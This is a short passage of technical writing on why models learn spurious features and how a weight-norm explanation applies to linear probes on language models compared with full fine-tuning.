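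Models can still rely on spurious features for other reasons. If a superficial cue improves prediction on the training text, any method that minimises the average loss will tend to use it. Learning order matters too, as it did for LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks, which also received new examples at every step. A fixed weight penalty can still favour high-variance directions, because Holstege and colleagues' argument does not need separable data.

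The account based on weight norm applies more directly to classifiers built on top of a language model. A linear probe with 4,096 features can usually separate a few thousand labelled examples, and its features stay fixed, so the weight norm needed to use each feature can be measured before any test. The account applies less clearly to fine-tuning the whole model, because fine-tuning usually ends long before the weights settle on a direction.
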